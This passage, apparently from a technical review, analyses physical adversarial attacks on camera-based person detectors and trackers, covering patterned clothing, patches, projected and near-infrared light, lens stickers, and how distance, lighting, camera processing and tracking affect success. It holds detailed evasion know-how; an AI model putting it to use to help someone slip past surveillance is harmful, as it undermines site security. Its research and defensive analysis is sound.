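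At 1.5 metres, the example camera would show that patch about 154 pixels wide, as large as a 40-centimetre patch at 2.5 metres. The result does not show whether the patch would work for a person across a car park. Twenty trials also leave a wide margin of error. If an attack succeeds 16 times out of 20, the measured rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%, so a ten-point difference between two combinations could easily be due to chance.

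Going out to just 4.5 metres was enough to defeat several older designs. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DePatch*, attached printed posters to the fronts of T-shirts, filmed three people wearing them and checked 108 frames per condition with YOLOv2. They compared their own design with earlier ones, including the patch of Thys and colleagues and two patterns designed for clothing, AdvTshirt and AdvTexture. The attack success rates were:

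| Poster | 1.5 m | 3 m | 4.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of Thys and colleagues | 12% | 59% | 0% |
| AdvTshirt | 22% | 67% | 17% |
| AdvTexture | 56% | 81% | 17% |
| DePatch | 70% | 90% | 83% |

Every design did best at 3 metres, so a shorter distance doesn't always help the attacker. At 1.5 metres, the wearer may have appeared larger than the people in the images used to compute the patterns. The sharp drop at 4.5 metres is harder to explain by resolution alone, since a 40-centimetre patch would still span 85 pixels on the example camera, or 28 after shrinking. Covering whole garments with the pattern helped. At that distance, clothes with AdvTexture succeeded in 33% of frames and clothes with DePatch in 86%.

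Zheng and colleagues found a similar decline in physical tests of patches and defences. They photographed 30 types of printed patch with a phone and report that average precision for people rose from 60% to 85% between 0 and 9 metres, although the shortest distance they list is 3 metres. They used 540 frames, or 18 per patch, spread over three distances, five light levels and many angles, which is too few to show reliably how distance affects any one patch. Across all the patches, though, precision most likely rose because the patches weakened with distance, since a person 9 metres away is hardly easier to detect than one at 3 metres.

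*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* reports tests that separate the effect of distance from the effect of the patch. The researchers stood life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities in a laboratory with controlled lighting and displayed the patches on a flat screen in front of them. This let them switch patches without moving anything and compare each one with a black screen and with random noise. As the distance grew from 2 to 9 metres, the detector's scores for the cut-outs generally fell even without an adversarial patch. The additional effect of the patches also generally shrank, but it jumped sharply at some distances. The superpixel patches beat the older patch at most distances.

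Those jumps suggest that a smooth line drawn through three or four measured distances could be misleading. The set-up also favoured the attacker, since a screen is flat and emits its own light, while a shirt folds and depends on ambient light.

Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) report the longest of these walks in *AdvSerial*, filmed with an actual surveillance camera. They computed patterns for several detectors and printed them on clothes that cover most of the body. They mounted the camera 3 metres high indoors and 5 metres high outdoors. It recorded 1,920 pixels across an 87.6-degree view, so the formula gives a pixel density of about 1,000 divided by the distance, almost the same as the example camera's.

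In the outdoor distance test, the wearer walked along the camera's line of sight, between 5 and 30 metres away. In good light, the detectors gave stable results across their working ranges when the person wore ordinary clothes. When the person wore the patterned clothes, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 mostly gave scores below the threshold of 0.5, and YOLOv5 detected the wearer only occasionally. Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR performed better at close range but got worse at medium and long range. In poor light, the detectors lost 2 to 5 metres of reliable range even for people in ordinary clothes, and the pattern made them fail at still shorter distances.

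These detectors therefore got worse with distance, while those in the phone test recovered. Both results can be right, because distance weakens the pattern and the detector at different rates. Suppose a detector gives a person in ordinary clothes a score of 0.90 at 9 metres and 0.55 at 28 metres. A faded pattern that lowers either score by 0.10 leaves 0.80 at 9 metres, well above the threshold, and 0.45 at 28 metres, just below it. The same reduction is enough at 28 metres because the score starts closer to the threshold. A garment also stays visible at greater distances than a patch. At 30 metres, a pattern covering 1.4 metres of the wearer's height is still about 15 pixels tall in the shrunken frame, while the 40-centimetre patch is only about 4.

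Huang and colleagues claim in their discussion that their attack is highly effective at up to 40 metres, but the walking test they report ends at 30 metres. Anyone testing it at 40 metres would first have to show that the detector still finds people in ordinary clothes at that distance. No detector in the phone-camera tests by Cheng, Hu and colleagues found them reliably beyond about 41 metres.

### Viewing angle and camera height

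Turning a flat patch away from the camera multiplies its apparent width by the cosine of the angle. The patch keeps 87% of its width at 30 degrees, 71% at 45, 50% at 60 and 17% at 80. At 10 metres, a 40-centimetre patch seen from 60 degrees to the side is 19 pixels wide in the full frame and 6 in the shrunken frame, the same width as the same patch seen head-on at 20 metres. Its height doesn't change, so the pattern also looks squeezed horizontally.

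The cut-out tests turned the targets up to 45 degrees sideways and 20 degrees vertically. The patches tended to work best head-on and weaken towards the sides, though not consistently, and they still had some effect at the widest angles. A patch turned 45 degrees still appears 71% as wide as it does head-on, so these tests didn't reach the angles at which its apparent width shrinks fastest. On real people, who also moved around and changed pose, both the superpixel patch and the older one failed in most of the positions and rotations that the researchers show. In phone tests by Zheng and colleagues, average precision with defences in place was 30 to 50% lower within 30 degrees of head-on than at other angles, which also suggests that the patches were most effective from near the front.

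A pattern that covers the whole garment stays visible when the wearer turns around, unlike a patch on the chest. In tests by Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, DePatch clothes succeeded in 96% of frames and AdvTexture clothes in 81%, averaged over all viewing directions.

Huang and colleagues measured the clothes' success rate from different directions, keeping the wearer 3 metres from the outdoor camera. This distance was presumably measured along the ground, because the camera was 5 metres up. Against YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, the clothes worked from most directions, but their success rate dropped close to zero in a few sectors behind the wearer. Against YOLOv5, they succeeded more than 80% of the time from the front and sides and less often from some angles behind. A wearer who walks past a camera eventually turns their back to it, and the clothes may then fail.

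The same cosine applies vertically when the camera is above the patch. For a camera 5 metres up and a patch on the chest 1.3 metres above the ground, the vertical difference is 3.7 metres. At a horizontal distance of 5 metres, the downward viewing angle is about 37 degrees, which shortens the patch's apparent height to 80% of its head-on value. At 30 metres, the angle is only 7 degrees and the loss is negligible. The view is therefore steepest close to the camera, where the pixel density is highest. If the camera points straight at the wearer, the patch appears tallest when the horizontal distance equals the vertical difference. For the example camera, the patch is about 52 pixels tall at 3.7 metres, compared with 26 pixels at 1 metre and 13 at 30 metres.

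Huang and colleagues tested steeper views than their walk covered by moving a virtual camera over computer-generated people in an arc with a 10-metre radius. Their pattern succeeded almost every time at downward angles of up to 60 degrees, but only about 57% of the time between 80 and 90 degrees, where the head and shoulders hide much of the torso. Two older patterns, AdvTexture and the natural-looking NatPatch, stayed above roughly 75% in that range. The researchers attribute this to uniform textures that remain visible on the shoulders.

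In the same simulation, the new pattern succeeded at least 95% of the time from behind. With a real camera, success was near zero in sectors behind the wearer, which contradicts that figure, although the two tests moved the camera differently. The simulated drop in success as the viewing angle nears vertical is plausible because it follows from simple geometry, but the 57% figure needs a physical test before anyone uses it to choose a camera position.

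### Walking, folds and hidden parts

People who cross a yard don't hold still. Huang and colleagues filmed five videos indoors and five outdoors, each with the same series of movements, and ran YOLOv5 on them. The detector found people in ordinary clothes every time. With patterned clothes, it found them in these shares of frames:

| Movement | AdvSerial | AdvReal | AdvTexture | NatPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
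| Standing | 9% | 14% | 8% | 75% |
| Turning around | 18% | 23% | 22% | 79% |
| Swinging the arms | 29% | 52% | 61% | 89% |
| Walking | 36% | 57% | 53% | 85% |
| Running | 16% | 42% | 49% | 83% |
| Sneaking | 8% | 12% | 17% | 73% |

AdvReal is another earlier pattern for clothing. The researchers computed the AdvSerial pattern for this detector, so its column shows a white-box attack. Even so, the detection rate was four times as high when walking as when standing. An evaluation that films a person standing in front of the camera would therefore overstate how well the clothes work for someone crossing a yard.

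At 25 frames per second, the test camera records 250 frames of a ten-second walk. With a 36% detection rate, the detector finds the wearer in about 90 of them. If a single detection triggers the alert, the attack fails. It may still work if the system needs an unbroken run of detections. Huang and colleagues found that their pattern disrupted some trackers badly and others hardly at all.

They suggest that large movements make the limbs cover parts of the pattern while exposing body features that the detector recognises. This explanation fits the results for swinging arms and walking, but not for running, which involves larger movements than walking but had less than half the detection rate. Ten videos are too few to show whether running really differs or something else about those sequences helped the attack.

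Moving cloth also folds, which hides a strip of the pattern and brings together parts that the attacker had placed apart. A fold tilts the fabric, so one side may face the camera while the other turns away, and it casts shadows that were not in the design. If a fold takes up 5 centimetres of cloth, the parts on either side move closer together by about 5 pixels in the example camera's shrunken frame at 3 metres, but by fewer than 2 at 10 metres. Folds should therefore disrupt the pattern most at close range, where the fine detail would otherwise reach the detector.

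A small fold can disable a whole pattern because attackers optimise all its parts together, without requiring any part to work alone. One area may lower the detector's score only when a neighbouring area has exactly the right colours and position. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues call this "self-coupling". In their physical tests, the patch by Thys and colleagues had a success rate of 2% with a tenth of the poster covered and 0% with three tenths covered.

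DePatch reduces this dependence by removing random blocks of the pattern while it is being computed, so that the remaining blocks have to work without them. It still succeeded in 89% of frames with a tenth of the poster covered and in 75% with three tenths covered. Cutting up a pattern can have a similar effect to covering it. Huang and colleagues cut pieces of the AdvReal pattern and joined them along less visible seams, and it stopped working. Their own pattern still worked after the same treatment.

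Both studies count a frame as a success for the attacker if the detector's box overlaps too little with the person's true position, so their success rates include some frames in which the detector still reports a person. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues note that DePatch sometimes makes a detector draw a "person" box in the wrong place. A system that reports any person in a closed yard would still sound the alarm in response to such a box.

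## Lighting, colour and camera processing

Even a pattern that is close, flat and facing the camera can fail if its colours come out wrong. The attacker computes the pattern as pixel values, which are then printed in ink on cloth. The values that a camera records from the ink depend on the light, the cloth and the camera's processing.

### How a camera records a colour

Every light source gives off more light at some wavelengths than at others. A surface reflects a certain share of the light at each wavelength, and the camera's red, green and blue cells each respond more strongly to some wavelengths than to others. Multiplying these three quantities at each wavelength and adding up the results gives the value for one colour channel:

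channel value = Σ E(λ) × R(λ) × S(λ), summed over all wavelengths λ

Here E is the strength of the light, R the reflectance of the surface and S the sensitivity of that channel's cells.

Different surfaces can produce the same red value in a camera. Suppose the camera's red cells respond equally to orange and deep red light and to nothing else. Ink A reflects 60% of orange light and 20% of deep red, while ink B reflects 40% of each. Under a lamp with 100 units of each colour, both inks produce a red value of 80. Under a lamp with 100 units of orange and 200 of deep red, ink A produces 100 and ink B produces 120. A border between the two inks therefore appears in the red channel only under the second lamp.

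Software that edits a finished image has only the sums recorded at each pixel, so it cannot calculate how the scene would have looked under a different lamp. This helps explain why Schack and colleagues could not imitate coloured light well in their indoor tests. They trained a small neural network to choose the changes in hue, brightness, contrast and saturation that best matched photographs taken under a coloured lamp. The network had to use all four kinds of change to imitate a single extra lamp, and the match was still poor. When they moved the real lamp around the colour wheel, the printed patch stopped working between about 200 and 300 degrees, roughly from blue to magenta. Changing the hue in software disturbed the patch only slightly, and at different hues from the real lamp.

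### Exposure and clipping

The exposure determines how large a number a given amount of light produces. An ordinary 8-bit image cannot store a value above 255, so the camera records anything brighter as 255. This is called clipping. Suppose a pattern has a dark tone that reflects 40% of the light and a light tone that reflects 70%:

| Exposure | Dark tone | Light tone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
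| One tenth of normal | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Normal | 100 | 175 | 75 |
| Doubled | 200 | 255 (clipped from 350) | 55 |
| Tripled | 255 (clipped from 300) | 255 (clipped from 525) | 0 |

At triple exposure, both tones are the same white and the pattern is gone. No later processing can bring it back. Underexposure shrinks the difference but keeps the tones in proportion, so software can amplify them again, along with the noise. (Real cameras also apply a tone curve, which changes the numbers but not the upper limit.)

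Schack and colleagues tested how lighting affects a printed patch designed to suppress every detection in a scene. They varied the light from 4 to 61 lux (a measure of the light falling on a surface) and fixed the camera's exposure so that the brighter settings would overexpose the image. Dimming the light had little effect on how well the patch worked. Once the image began to overexpose, the patch stopped working, and the detector did as well as it did without a patch. A digital copy of the patch, pasted into the images, worked equally well at every brightness.

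Unlike the first patch, a second one, which covered part of a single object, mostly worked better in brighter light. On a picture of a person, the detector's confidence was 0.63 at 4 lux, 0.40 at 10 lux and 0.01 at 61 lux, compared with 0.70 in normal light without the patch. On a tennis racket, the same type of patch worked less well in brighter light, with confidence rising from 0.06 at 10 lux to 0.71 at 61 lux. The researchers suggest that the second patch clipped less because it had fewer bright spots, but they say the difference needs more testing. An operator therefore can't assume that brighter lighting defeats patches.

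The lux figures also apply only to that set-up. An office has around 500 lux, and cameras work there because they shorten the exposure automatically. Surveillance cameras do the same, but they can still clip part of a picture, such as a sunlit strip across a shaded yard. A pattern on someone's clothing may be visible on one side of the strip and appear as a white blur in the middle of it.

The same study found that software simulates rotation much better than lighting. In both photographs and software, the scene-wide patch kept working when the researchers turned it up to about 40 degrees sideways or up and down, but failed when they rotated it more than 20 degrees clockwise or anticlockwise within the picture. The digital patch was stronger throughout, but it failed at similar angles. Tests on image files are therefore a better guide to the angles at which a patch fails than to the lighting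 in which it fails.

### White balance, noise reduction and compression

White balance corrects for the colour of the light. The camera estimates how a neutral grey surface would look in the scene and multiplies each colour channel by the factor needed to make that surface grey. If a grey wall under a warm lamp comes out as 200 red, 150 green and 100 blue, the factors are 0.75, 1 and 1.5, and the corrected wall is 150 in every channel.

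The camera's colour correction can be wrong when a surface, rather than the light, is coloured. If the wall is really orange and the light is neutral, the same correction turns a red part of a shirt from (180, 60, 40) into a duller (135, 60, 60). The colours of a pattern in the image therefore depend partly on what else is in view, which the wearer doesn't control.

Random variation becomes a problem in dim light. A sensor cell that collects 10,000 photons typically varies by about 100, or 1%, while one that collects 100 varies by about 10, or 10%. In *SLAP*, a study of projected light, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021) had to take the median of ten frames to measure a colour reliably, because pixel values changed between frames even when the scene did not. They also found that their camera needed a few frames to settle on the right value after a new colour appeared.

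Cameras reduce noise by averaging neighbouring pixels or successive frames. This smooths away fine detail in a pattern, and averaging across frames can also smear a person who is walking. Schack and colleagues simulated the loss of detail by blurring images in software. The patch had no effect on the detector under heavy blur and began to work only when enough detail remained.

Compression usually preserves less detail in colour than in brightness. Many video formats store one brightness value per pixel but only one colour value for each block of two by two pixels. In the example camera's full frame, a pixel covers about 1 centimetre at 10 metres, so the colour detail is no finer than about 2 centimetres. A pattern of small red and green areas of equal brightness would lose more detail than a pattern of small black and white areas.

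### Colours that a printer cannot make

A screen can show colours that no mixture of a printer's inks can reproduce. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed 50 colours and compared the intended values with those their camera recorded. They described the relationship with a straight line for each channel:

recorded value = k × intended value + b

If each intended pixel value were multiplied by k = 0.6 and then increased by b = 40, the range would shrink from 0–255 to 40–193. Deep blacks would become grey, and bright colours would fade. Schack and colleagues found a similar change in a photograph of their patch. The photograph had weaker colours and softer edges than the file they had printed.

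Attackers try to avoid such losses by adding a penalty for unprintable colours, the non-printability score, while they compute the pattern. Lovisotto and colleagues credit it to Sharif's group, which made the adversarial eyeglass frames. A common version, which Thys and colleagues used for their cardboard patch, starts with a list of colours that the printer can produce and adds up the following distance for every pixel of the pattern:

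penalty for one pixel = distance from its colour to the nearest printable colour

Suppose a pixel is a vivid green with red, green and blue values of (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) on a scale from 0 to 1, and the nearest printable colour is (0.2, 0.7, 0.3). The differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, so the distance is √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01) ≈ 0.24. A dull brown that is on the list of printable colours adds no penalty. The program keeps the vivid green only if it helps the attack by more than the penalty, so the score discourages unprintable colours without ruling them out.

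Yuan and Zhang list the score among the usual tools for physical attacks, but it only addresses printing. A printable colour can still look different on another fabric, under another lamp or through another camera.

### One patch on six cameras

Two cameras pointed at the same scene produce different images because their makers choose different sensors, colour corrections and noise filters. Wei, Wang and colleagues measured how much these differences affect adversarial patches in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (2024). They photographed one person with a patch and one without, using two cameras and four smartphones, and ran the detector YOLOv5 on the pictures. Each patch appeared in 20 photographs per device, taken over four sessions.

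They also computed a new patch in three ways. For one version, they ignored the camera. For another, they passed the patch through a simulation of camera processing whose settings varied at random. For the full version, they alternated between two steps: a program changed the patch to hide the person, then changed the simulated processing to make the patch fail. The attack success rates were:

| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung |
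|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of Thys and colleagues | 20% | 35% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| New patch, camera ignored | 55% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 75% |
| New patch, random processing | 75% | 65% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 50% |
| New patch, hardest processing | 95% | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 95% |

The older patch worked in 7 of 20 photographs from the Canon and in none from the iPhone. That difference is probably real, but a difference of two photographs, such as the one between the Redmi and the Sony, could easily be chance. A random-noise patch did not work on any device. Someone who tested the older patch only on the Canon would have overestimated how well it works on most of the other devices, and would have dismissed it after testing only on the iPhone.

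Simulating the camera accounts for only part of the improvement. The new patch averaged 70% without this simulation, compared with 17.5% for the older one. Simulating random camera processing during design brought no improvement (68%), while searching for the hardest processing and designing against it raised the average to 96%. An attacker who doesn't know the camera model can therefore prepare for many models at once, and a site gains little lasting protection from using an unusual camera.

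Wei and colleagues describe camera processing as a natural defence that weakens attacks, but their own tests on image files give little support for this. Under four simulated processing settings, the older patch succeeded against 23% to 38% of people, compared with 20% without the simulation. Random noise also became slightly more effective, so the processing probably made people a little harder to detect in general.

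JPEG compression also failed as a defence. When the researchers applied it to the photographs, the full version's success rate fell only from 96% to 93%, and the success rates of the two weaker versions rose from about 70% to 90%. Surveillance video often loses more detail than a JPEG photograph, so the exact figures may differ, but operators shouldn't rely on compression to remove a pattern.

The study included no surveillance cameras, and its simulation left out exposure time, aperture and sensor sensitivity. The rule for counting detections can also change the result. T-SEA, another earlier patch, succeeded against 45% of people in the image files but in at most 5% of the photographs from any device. T-SEA tends to make the detector draw extra, badly placed boxes. The test on image files ignored a box that overlapped too little with the person, while the test on photographs counted the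 person as detected even if the box covered only half the body.

### Adapting a pattern to its surroundings

Attackers can also compute a pattern for the light and colours of a particular place. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents clothes designed to hide people from detectors on drones. The program estimates the brightness, direction and colour of the light from a background picture, then shows a computer-generated person wearing the pattern in that light. It also shifts the clothes' colours towards a palette suited to the surroundings, such as jungle green or urban grey.

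The colour matching raised the similarity between clothes and background from 64% to 75%. In digital tests, the pattern succeeded 93% of the time against Faster R-CNN, the detector used to compute it, and 40% to 96% of the time against seven other detectors. The researchers then printed the clothes and filmed a wearer outdoors from a drone. They report that the attack still worked as the pose, angle and distance changed, but give no separate results for different light levels.

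It is unclear how much the lighting estimate contributes. The colour-matching test measured how well the clothes blended in, not how often the detector missed the wearer. Clothes matched to grass also stop matching when the wearer walks onto concrete.

### Near-infrared cameras at night

Silicon sensors also respond to near-infrared light, which people can't see. By day, this light would distort the colours, so many surveillance cameras block it with a filter. When it gets dark, the camera moves the filter aside and switches on near-infrared lamps, usually mounted around the lens. Niu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain the effect on the picture in *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems*.

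The lamps emit most of their light near 850 nanometres, so only wavelengths close to that still matter in the sum. The red, green and blue cells are about equally sensitive there, which makes the image grey. Many dyed fabrics also reflect similar amounts of near-infrared light, whatever their colour by day. Suppose two dyes reflect 10% and 50% of red light but 60% and 64% of near-infrared light. If full reflection gives a value of 255, their red values by day are 26 and 128, a difference of 102. At night, their values are 153 and 163, a difference of 10.

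A pattern that works by day may be almost blank at night. Niu and colleagues didn't test a daytime attack at night, but in their night images the colours and prints of ordinary clothes largely disappear. Inks and fabrics vary, so an operator has to film a particular shirt in night mode to know whether it still works.

Night mode creates its own weaknesses. Most clothes look plain and pale in it, so the images used to train a detector contain few people with strong light and dark areas. Those areas are easier to produce because the lamps are near the lens. A surface that reflects light back towards its source sends it almost straight into the lens and can clip to white. If the camera then shortens the exposure, the rest of the picture gets darker. Reflective safety clothing works on the same principle, so operators should check that their cameras still detect staff who wear it.

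Niu and colleagues used these effects to attack YOLOv5. They needed only the detector's scores, not its weights. They photographed people in different poses and from all sides, with these results:

| Distance | People detected without the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 100% | 76% |
| 4 m | 99% | 91% |
| 5 m | 96% | 96% |

Unlike many printed patches, the attack became stronger with distance. The researchers explain that at close range the dark areas were not completely dark, and the head, hands and feet were easier to make out. They expect the attack to matter at normal surveillance distances but didn't test beyond 5 metres. Farther away, less of the lamps' light reaches the wearer and returns, so the trend may not continue.

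Retraining YOLOv5 on night images made it more vulnerable. In digital tests, the attack succeeded 56% of the time against the standard version and 94% of the time against one retrained on 13,000 infrared frames. A control with no computed pattern defeated the retrained version in 76% of cases and the standard one in under 1%. The likely cause is a lack of variety in the training frames, which showed only 13 people. An operator who retrains a detector for night use needs footage of many people in many kinds of clothing.

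### Thermal cameras and attacks on two sensors

Thermal cameras work at much longer wavelengths than near-infrared cameras and need no lamp. The printed colour of a shirt has little effect on the image. A surface emits heat roughly in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature above absolute zero. Skin at 30°C emits about 23% more than a wall at 15°C, while the outside of a jacket at 20°C emits only about 7% more. On a summer evening when the wall is also at 30°C, most of the contrast between skin and wall disappears without any attack.

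To fool a thermal detector, an attacker has to change the pattern of surface temperatures or how much heat the surface emits. Niu and colleagues list earlier attacks that used heat sources, insulating clothing, or small warm and cool areas on the body. Unlike a printed pattern, a temperature pattern changes as the body warms the cloth and the air cools it.

Some sites combine a colour camera with a thermal one, so an attack has to work on both. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) tests clothes designed for this. Volunteers in groups of two to four wore these clothes, ordinary ones or randomly patterned ones, or held a patch from an earlier attack. The researchers filmed them with a phone and a thermal camera at the same time and took 5,220 image pairs from 116 videos. They report that the clothes evaded, across a range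 of scenes, angles and distances, several detectors that combine the two images in different ways.

A second sensor therefore makes an attack harder but does not guarantee protection. The researchers left two earlier attacks out of their physical comparison because they lacked the special materials needed to reproduce them. An attacker would need those materials too, whereas anyone with an office printer can make a patch for a colour camera.

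### Attacks that project light

An attacker can project a pattern instead of wearing one. The attacker can switch it off afterwards and doesn't have to touch the target, but needs equipment, a clear line of sight and fairly dim surroundings. A projector can only add light to a surface, so if the ambient light is A and the projector adds P, the brightest parts of the pattern are (A + P) / A times as bright as the unlit parts.

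Lovisotto and colleagues projected patterns onto a stop sign to hide it from the cameras of self-driving cars. Their projector could add about 800 lux. They computed a separate pattern for each light level and detector, then filmed the sign from different distances and angles:

| Ambient light | Brightest parts compared with unlit parts | Success against YOLOv3 | Success against Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
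| 120 lux | 7.7 times | 100% | 97% |
| 300 lux | 3.7 times | 97% | 14% |
| 600 lux | 2.3 times | 18% | 0.4% |

On a sunny day with 18,000 lux, the ratio would be only 1.04. The researchers conclude that during the day the attack is practical only below about 400 lux, such as on dark overcast days or around sunrise and sunset. In a driving test shortly before sunset, at about 120 lux, patterns computed indoors hid the sign from both detectors in more than 77% of frames.

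Brighter light reduced transfer between detectors more than it reduced white-box success. At 120 lux, the pattern computed for YOLOv3 also hid the sign from Mask R-CNN in 73% of frames. At 300 lux, it still worked against YOLOv3 almost every time, but against Mask R-CNN in only 4% of frames. An attacker who doesn't know the detector can therefore use a narrower range of light levels than one who does.

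The 400-lux limit applies to that equipment, not to projected light in general. In 2026, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, projected near-infrared patterns onto traffic signs. People can't see these patterns, but cameras without an infrared filter record them. In simulations, the success rates for two kinds of attack changed with the ambient light as follows:

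| Ambient light | Speed limit misread as the lowest limit | Sign hidden from YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 96% | 100% |
| 1,000 lux | 96% | 100% |
| 3,000 lux | 81% | 99% |
| 4,000 lux | 41% | 95% |
| 5,000 lux | 5% | 85% |

At 5,000 lux, it became almost impossible to make a classifier read one particular wrong speed limit, but hiding a sign still usually worked. A targeted attack needs enough contrast to produce one specific error, while many different disturbances can hide a sign.

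The physical tests took place at about 1,000 lux, with ten patterns for each kind of attack. From the standard camera position for each attack, all the patterns worked indoors and 80% to 100% worked outdoors. From a moving car, the attacks succeeded in 80% to 99% of frames. The results for 3,000 lux and above come only from simulation.

Neither study projected patterns onto people. A traffic sign is flat, reflects light well and doesn't move, so the attacker can line up the projection once. A person walking across a yard would move out of the projection, and folds in their clothes would distort it. Lovisotto and colleagues say that an object's shape, size and material all limit the attack. The infrared version also depends on the camera's filter, which in a typical day-and-night surveillance camera would block most of the pattern by day. At night, when the filter is moved aside, the pattern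 would have to compete with light from the camera's own lamps, a situation that Zimmer and colleagues didn't test.

### Stickers on the lens

An attacker who can reach the camera can change the light just before it enters the lens. Li, Schmidt and Kolter placed a mostly transparent sticker with small printed dots over a lens. The lens can't focus on something so close, so each dot appears in the image as a faint, blurry spot. The spot mixes its own colour with whatever is behind it:

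new value = (1 − α) × original value + α × dot's value

If α, the strength of the dot, is 0.3, a dot with a value of 200 changes a pixel value of 100 to 130. The blur rules out the fine detail that digital attacks use, so the attacker can choose little more than the colours and positions of the dots.

Even so, the sticker made a classifier of everyday objects give the attacker's chosen wrong label about half the time, such as "computer mouse" for a keyboard. The researchers had full knowledge of the classifier and computed each sticker for one type of object. They didn't test the stickers on a detector that searches a scene for people.

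The sticker affects every frame while it stays in place, and the person who benefits from it doesn't have to wear anything. But somebody has to reach the camera, which may be several metres up and in view of another camera. Once there, they could also cover the lens or turn the camera away, although anyone who checked the video would notice either much sooner than a few faint spots.

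## Video tracking and multiple cameras

Unlike a sticker on the lens, a pattern on clothing works in only some frames. Tracking software can often make up for the missed detections, so an attacker has to evade detection for many consecutive frames or cause the tracker to confuse one person with another.

### How a tracker bridges a gap

Most trackers work from the detector's boxes. For each new frame, the tracker predicts the position of each person it is following. It usually does this with a Kalman filter, which estimates position and speed from earlier frames and assumes steady movement. It then pairs the predicted boxes with the detected ones to minimize the total mismatch. If a path has no matching box, the tracker marks it as lost but keeps predicting the person's position.

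Suppose a person is 40 pixels wide in the image and moves 4 pixels to the right per frame. The detector finds their left edge at pixel 300, misses them for 10 frames and then finds them at pixel 346. The new box doesn't overlap the old one. But the tracker has moved its prediction to pixel 344, where the intersection over union with the new box is 0.90, so it continues the same path.

Wojke, Bewley and Paulus (2017), in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric*, added appearance matching to this method. Their tracker, DeepSORT, summarises each person's picture as 128 numbers and compares them with up to 100 earlier summaries for each path. After a long gap in detections, appearance is a better guide than predicted position. On a standard benchmark, this cut identity switches, in which a person's path gets a new label, from 1,423 to 781.

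*ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses low-scoring detection boxes that most trackers discard. It first matches boxes that score above 0.6, then tries to match the weaker ones to the remaining paths by position. If a pattern lowers someone's score from 0.9 to 0.3, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 does not report that person, but ByteTrack may still use the weak box to continue their path. The survey *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) describes ByteTrack and its derivatives as central to current tracking.

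In their inventors' tests, both trackers kept a path for 30 frames after losing the object, or 1.2 seconds at 25 frames per second. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites a recommended setting of two seconds, or 60 frames at 30 frames per second. The paper estimates that an attack that only suppresses detections would need a success rate of at least 98% to outlast that period, more than any attack achieved at the time. Even at 98%, if each frame were independent, the attack would cause 60 misses in a row only about 30% of the time (0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30).

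### Why misses come in runs

Huang and colleagues ran YOLOv5 on 525 real images of their patterned clothes. The person's score fell below 0.5 in 392 of them, or 74.8%. If the detector missed each frame of a video independently with that probability, the chance of missing 25 in a row, or one second of video, would be:

0.748²⁵ ≈ 0.0007, or 0.07%

Even a ten-second walk would contain such a run only about 4% of the time.

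If a pattern works in one frame of real video, it will probably work in the next, so the frames are not independent. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second moves less than 6 centimetres between frames, so the light, the viewing angle and the folds in their clothes hardly change. Their posture and direction, which strongly affect whether the pattern works, also tend to stay the same for many frames.

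Suppose the detector misses the wearer in 98% of frames when they face the camera and in 51.6% when they face away. If they spend half their time each way, the average is still 74.8%. In a second spent facing the camera, the chance of 25 straight misses is 0.98²⁵ ≈ 60%. For a second picked at random, it is about 30%, more than 400 times what it would be if every frame had an independent 74.8% chance of a miss.

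Attackers can also design patterns to cause long runs of missed detections. Huang and colleagues computed their pattern on sequences of eight frames, and penalised each detection more heavily the longer the run of misses it interrupted. They tested the pattern at a simulated intersection with a camera mounted 4.5 metres up. YOLOv2 missed the wearer for a median of about 11 consecutive frames and a maximum of about 29. The earlier AdvReal pattern caused only brief gaps in detection.

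At 25 frames per second, those gaps would last 0.4 and 1.2 seconds, so a tracker that keeps lost paths for 30 frames could in principle bridge them all. The gaps also don't prove that misses cluster. In another test, the pattern defeated YOLOv2 in 89.71% of images, and if the detector missed the target independently in each frame at that rate, runs of misses would average about 10 frames. Huang and colleagues did not measure how well the result in one frame predicts the result in the next.

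An attacker has an easier task before the tracker has a path to continue. DeepSORT deletes a new path unless it finds a matching box in each of the first three frames, and the setting that Jia and colleagues cite requires six. If the detector finds the wearer in 25.2% of frames, independently each time, a ten-second walk at 25 frames per second contains three detections in a row about 95% of the time but six in a row only about 5% of the time. The stricter rule filters out stray boxes, but it also makes it much easier to go untracked. (Detections cluster too, so the true figure for six would be higher than 5%.)

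### Four trackers, one pattern

Huang and colleagues also tested four trackers with and without the pattern. They report how often each tracker failed and the longest stretch for which it lost the person:

| Tracker | Failure rate without a pattern | With AdvSerial | With AdvReal | Longest loss without a pattern | With AdvSerial | With AdvReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | 8% | 89% | 61% | 8 frames | 47 frames | 17 frames |
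| DeepSORT | 8% | 57% | 29% | 10 frames | 74 frames | 39 frames |
| QDTrack | 15% | 29% | 37% | 13 frames | 13 frames | 12 frames |
| SiamRPN++ | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6 frames | 8 frames | 6 frames |

The AdvSerial pattern added about 81 percentage points to ByteTrack's failure rate, 49 to DeepSORT's, 15 to QDTrack's and less than 2 to SiamRPN++'s.

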